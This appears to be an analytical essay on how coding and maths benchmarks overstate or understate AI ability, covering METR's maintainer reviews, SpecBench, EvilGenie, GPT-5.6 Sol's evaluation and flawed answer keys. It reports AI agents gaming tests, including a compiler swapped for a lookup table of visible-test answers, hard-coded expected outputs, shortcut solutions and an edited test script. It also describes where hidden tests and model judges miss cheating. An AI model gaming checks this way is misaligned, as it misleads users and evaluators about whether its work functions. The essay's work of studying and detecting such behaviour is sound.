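The reviewers also received 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68 percent of them. Reviewers evidently disagree with each other or with their predecessors, so METR divided every AI acceptance rate by 0.68. If reviewers accept 34 percent of a model's changes, its adjusted rate is 50 percent.

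After this adjustment, the tests' pass rate was on average 24.2 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rate, compared with 34.9 points without it. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58 percent of issues and that maintainers accepted about 23 percent, or 33 percent after adjustment.

The adjustment is a special case of the Rogan–Gladen formula, with a sensitivity of 0.68 and a specificity of 1. It corrects for good changes that reviewers reject, but it assumes that they never accept a bad one. It also treats 0.68 as exact, although that rate is based on 47 changes and could easily be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.81, which would put the adjusted gap anywhere from about 16 to 30 points. The gap is real, but METR's standard error of 2.7 points understates the uncertainty in its size.

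The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, which had a single reviewer. METR acknowledges that its evidence for a widening gap is weak. The tests' pass rate rose 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' acceptance rate, but the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release.

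The study does not rule out that the models could write acceptable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor can usually revise a change after a review. Many rejections were for problems with style and project conventions, which better instructions might prevent. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better.

METR also expresses the gap in terms of a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon on these issues was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and about eight minutes when judged by the maintainers' decisions. SWE-bench Verified has too narrow a range of task lengths to give precise values, but METR considers the large difference between them its most robust result from this analysis.

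### SpecBench and its hidden tests

METR's agents didn't see the tests that graded them, but many developers show an agent their tests and let it work until they all pass, which makes the tests a target. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the score on those visible tests then overstates how well the program works. It has 30 programming tasks, from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Each task has a written specification and two sets of tests. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine features as a real user would. For example, visible tests might check separately that a database can join two tables and group rows, while a hidden test requires it to do both at once.

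Their measure is

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

The agents nearly always did well on the visible tests, whichever model they used, but scored lower on the hidden tests. The gap between the two scores was generally larger for weaker models. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had an average gap of 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on which of three search methods it used.

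Larger programs had larger gaps too. The worst gap was 21 points among tasks with reference solutions under 10,000 lines, and 100 points among those above 25,000 lines. The paper's headline figure is a rise of 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size, though the body of the paper gives 27. This figure describes the 90th percentile of runs, not the average. Program size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

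In one run, selecting by visible test score made the result worse. An agent had to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. At one point it had a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. Later it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a table of 2,900 lines, and wrote a program that looked up the answers. This passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search method kept whichever version had the higher visible score, so it discarded the real compiler.

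Zhao and colleagues call the gap a measure of reward hacking, but deliberate tricks like this one were rare. Far more often, the agent had written separate code for each feature, and the pieces didn't work together. For this reason, one database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. That is a serious fault, but an honest programmer who lacked the skill could make the same mistake.

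An experiment with more visible tests supports this reading. When the researchers showed agents tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agents could already do the work but had not been prompted to. The gap on the compiler task grew by 25 points. On several other tasks it barely changed, probably because the work was hard.

Another weakness of the gap is that it is zero both for a program that fails everything and for a perfect one. In the compiler task runs, gaps ranged from 0 for versions that didn't work to 99 for lookup tables. Anyone comparing agents should look at the hidden score first and use the gap only to see how misleading the visible score was.

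The researchers also tested a 186,000-line compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. It passed 97.8 percent of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3 percent of the hidden ones. Its developers had never used either set, so the difference can't come from gaming the tests. Nearly all of it came from 61 hidden tests that check whether the compiler rejects invalid programs, such as one that gives a function too many inputs. The developers had relied on a well-known test collection that checks only valid programs, so they had no sign of the problem.

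In this case, though, 150 of the hidden tests, about half, came from the same collection that the developers had used, so they weren't really held out. The compiler passes that entire collection. Without those 150, it passed about 99 of the other 149 tests, or 66 percent, and the gap grows to about 31 points, more than twice the published 14.5.

An earlier study, which the same team includes as an appendix, shows how easy it is to mistake an ordinary shortfall for gaming. Agents tried to speed up small graphics-chip programs used in training AI models. The researchers counted a result as reward hacking if the program ran faster in isolation but the whole training run didn't, and 73.8 percent of results met this definition. But if a program takes up 2 percent of a training run and the agent honestly makes it 1.5 times as fast, the whole run speeds up by less than 1 percent, which measurement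 noise could easily hide. The audit would be right that the user gained little, but that doesn't mean the agent cheated.

### EvilGenie and the language-model judge

Hidden tests added surprisingly little in *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), given how much they reveal in SpecBench. The benchmark uses 154 hard problems from programming contests and makes cheating easy, because the agent works in a folder that contains the tests and their expected answers and can read or change any file. The researchers held out a random 30 percent of each problem's tests, up to ten, as hidden tests. They also had language models judge whether each finished program cheated, and checked whether the agent had edited the test files. People reviewed whatever these methods flagged.

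On the 145 problems with sound tests, outright cheating was rare. OpenAI's Codex wrote expected answers into its program on 0.7 percent of them and Claude Code did so on 2.1 percent. Google's Gemini CLI never did, but it once modified the test script. Claude Code also gave "heuristic" solutions on 20.7 percent of the problems, using shortcuts that work on many inputs but don't solve the problem in general, such as always answering zero for large inputs.

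The hidden tests did not reliably separate honest attempts from cheating and heuristic solutions. Across all three agents, 14 programs passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. Reviewers classed seven of these as cheating and three as heuristic solutions. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three other heuristic solutions, all from Claude Code, passed every visible and hidden test.

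GPT-5, acting as the judge, did better. On the problems with sound tests, it raised one false alarm and missed no known case of cheating. But Codex and Claude Code had produced only four such cases in total, and a judge that misses half of all cheating would still catch all four about 6 percent of the time. People reviewed the programs that at least one method had flagged but only spot-checked the rest, so any cheating that every method missed would probably not have been counted.

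EvilGenie and SpecBench disagree mostly because the two teams made their hidden tests differently. EvilGenie's hidden tests are a random sample from the same collection as the visible ones. They catch a program that has memorised particular answers, but a shortcut that works on the visible tests will usually work on these too. A program that is wrong on 5 percent of inputs has a 60 percent chance of passing ten random tests (0.95¹⁰ = 0.60). SpecBench's hidden tests are designed to check combinations of features that the visible ones leave out, so they can expose a weakness that more tests of single features would miss.

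EvilGenie's tasks are also easier to judge than SpecBench's, because contest solutions are short and an expected answer written into one is easy to spot. Gabor and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble with large programs, and they cite another benchmark where judges did substantially worse on real software projects than on contest problems. Even a perfect cheating detector couldn't replace SpecBench's hidden tests. It should find no cheating in the database whose features didn't work together, but that database would still fail most of its hidden tests.

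To tell whether an agent is trying to fool the tests, a developer should therefore have the code reviewed. Random hidden tests are an easy extra check for memorised answers. To find out whether the software works, the developer needs hidden tests that resemble real use.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and how to score cheating

Detecting a cheating attempt still leaves the question of how to score it. Usually the choice makes little difference because cheating is rare. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found a higher rate of detected cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. The model's time horizon depended almost entirely on the scoring rule, as R&D World reported:

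| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement of what the model can do, and 270 hours is far beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably.

Suppose the model attempts a long task ten times. It succeeds four times without cheating, fails twice without cheating, and cheats four times. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 80 percent if cheating counts as success, and 67 percent if the evaluator discards the runs with cheating, leaving four successes in six. The time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds 50 percent of the time, so this task is beyond the horizon under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating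 as failure, and within it under the other two.

If a model cheats mainly when it is stuck, discarding the suspect runs removes its failures and makes it look more capable. It also loses data where data is scarcest. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR would have had to throw away results from some of its most informative tasks. That loss explains much of the very wide interval around the 71-hour estimate.

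Counting cheating as failure makes sense for someone who wants to know how much work the model will do as asked. The resulting score probably understates the model's ability, because the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. The score could also be too high if METR missed some of the cheating and counted those runs as successes. METR had unusually good access for detecting cheating, including the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), but had to let OpenAI's communications and legal staff review and approve its post.

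An evaluator can avoid some of this trouble by choosing the rule before seeing the results and reporting the rate of cheating separately. The rate matters because a time horizon of 11.3 hours means something different for a model that rarely cheats than for one that often does.

### When the fault is in the test

In the cases so far, scores were mostly too high, but a benchmark's tests can also make scores too low by rejecting correct work. SWE-bench Verified has had both problems. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4 percent of these had flawed tests that reject correct solutions, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. People had already screened the benchmark for this fault when they created the "Verified" version.

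The 59.4 percent applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited. It amounts to about 82 problems, so at least 16.4 percent of the full 500 have bad tests. We can't tell from the audit how much higher the true share is, because OpenAI didn't draw the 138 problems at random. Bad tests are one reason models fail, so they are probably more common among those 138 than among the other 362.

Choosing problems that models fail also affects the kind of fault an audit finds. Such a sample is likely to include tests that are too strict, because they make models fail, while tests that are lenient enough to pass bad code will mostly be among the problems that models seem to solve. Nearly all of the reviews by METR's maintainers covered code that had passed. OpenAI's finding that tests were too strict is therefore consistent with METR's finding that code passed without being good enough.

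METR also made a small check for tests that reject valid changes, the problem OpenAI had examined. Its maintainers looked at 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue (3.7 percent) where the tests had rejected a valid change. This figure and OpenAI's 59.4 percent measure different things, because a test can be capable of rejecting a correct solution even if the particular change it rejected was wrong. METR's sample was also small, not random, and drawn from only three of the 12 projects. The maintainers were strict, turning down a third of the human changes, so they may have rejected some AI changes that did fix the issue.

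OpenAI's audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises scores. If a test requires a detail that the problem description never mentions, a model that works from the description will probably fail, while one that remembers the original fix will pass. A similar pattern appeared in EvilGenie, where Codex wrote expected answers into its program on four of the nine problems whose tests were faulty or rejected valid answers, compared with one of the 145 sound problems. So an overly strict test lowers the scores of models that solve problems honestly but may not affect those that use memorized or hard-coded answers.

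In July 2026, OpenAI published a similar review of SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark that also takes its tasks from real projects. According to OpenAI, the benchmark's problems arise because programmers wrote the tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with the maintainers, and never meant them to accept every correct solution. The issue description, the merged code and the tests therefore don't always match. For instance, if the description asks for an error message and the test requires the original programmer's exact wording, almost every correct solution will fail, which again makes scores too low.

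Mathematics benchmarks avoid disputes about style, but their answer keys can be wrong. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard problems from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. In June 2026, Epoch released a corrected version and reported on its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* that the update addressed errors in 42 percent of all the problems. This can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 59.4 percent, which refers to a selected group.

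Errors in an answer key usually lower scores, especially those of the best models, because a model that solves the problem correctly gets no credit. Suppose that 10 of 50 answers in a key are wrong and that the errors are unrelated to difficulty. A model that can solve 90 percent of the problems will score 72 percent, and one that can solve 20 percent will score 16 percent. The better model loses 18 points and the weaker one 4, so the gap between them shrinks from 70 points to 56. Errors in the key would have barely changed the scores when models could solve hardly any of the problems.

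After a benchmark is corrected, its new scores also can't be compared directly with its old ones. FrontierMath's hardest tier had 50 problems at launch and has 43 in the corrected version, so a model's score can change even if its answers stay the same. To measure progress across the correction, researchers have to regrade the older models' answers on the new set.
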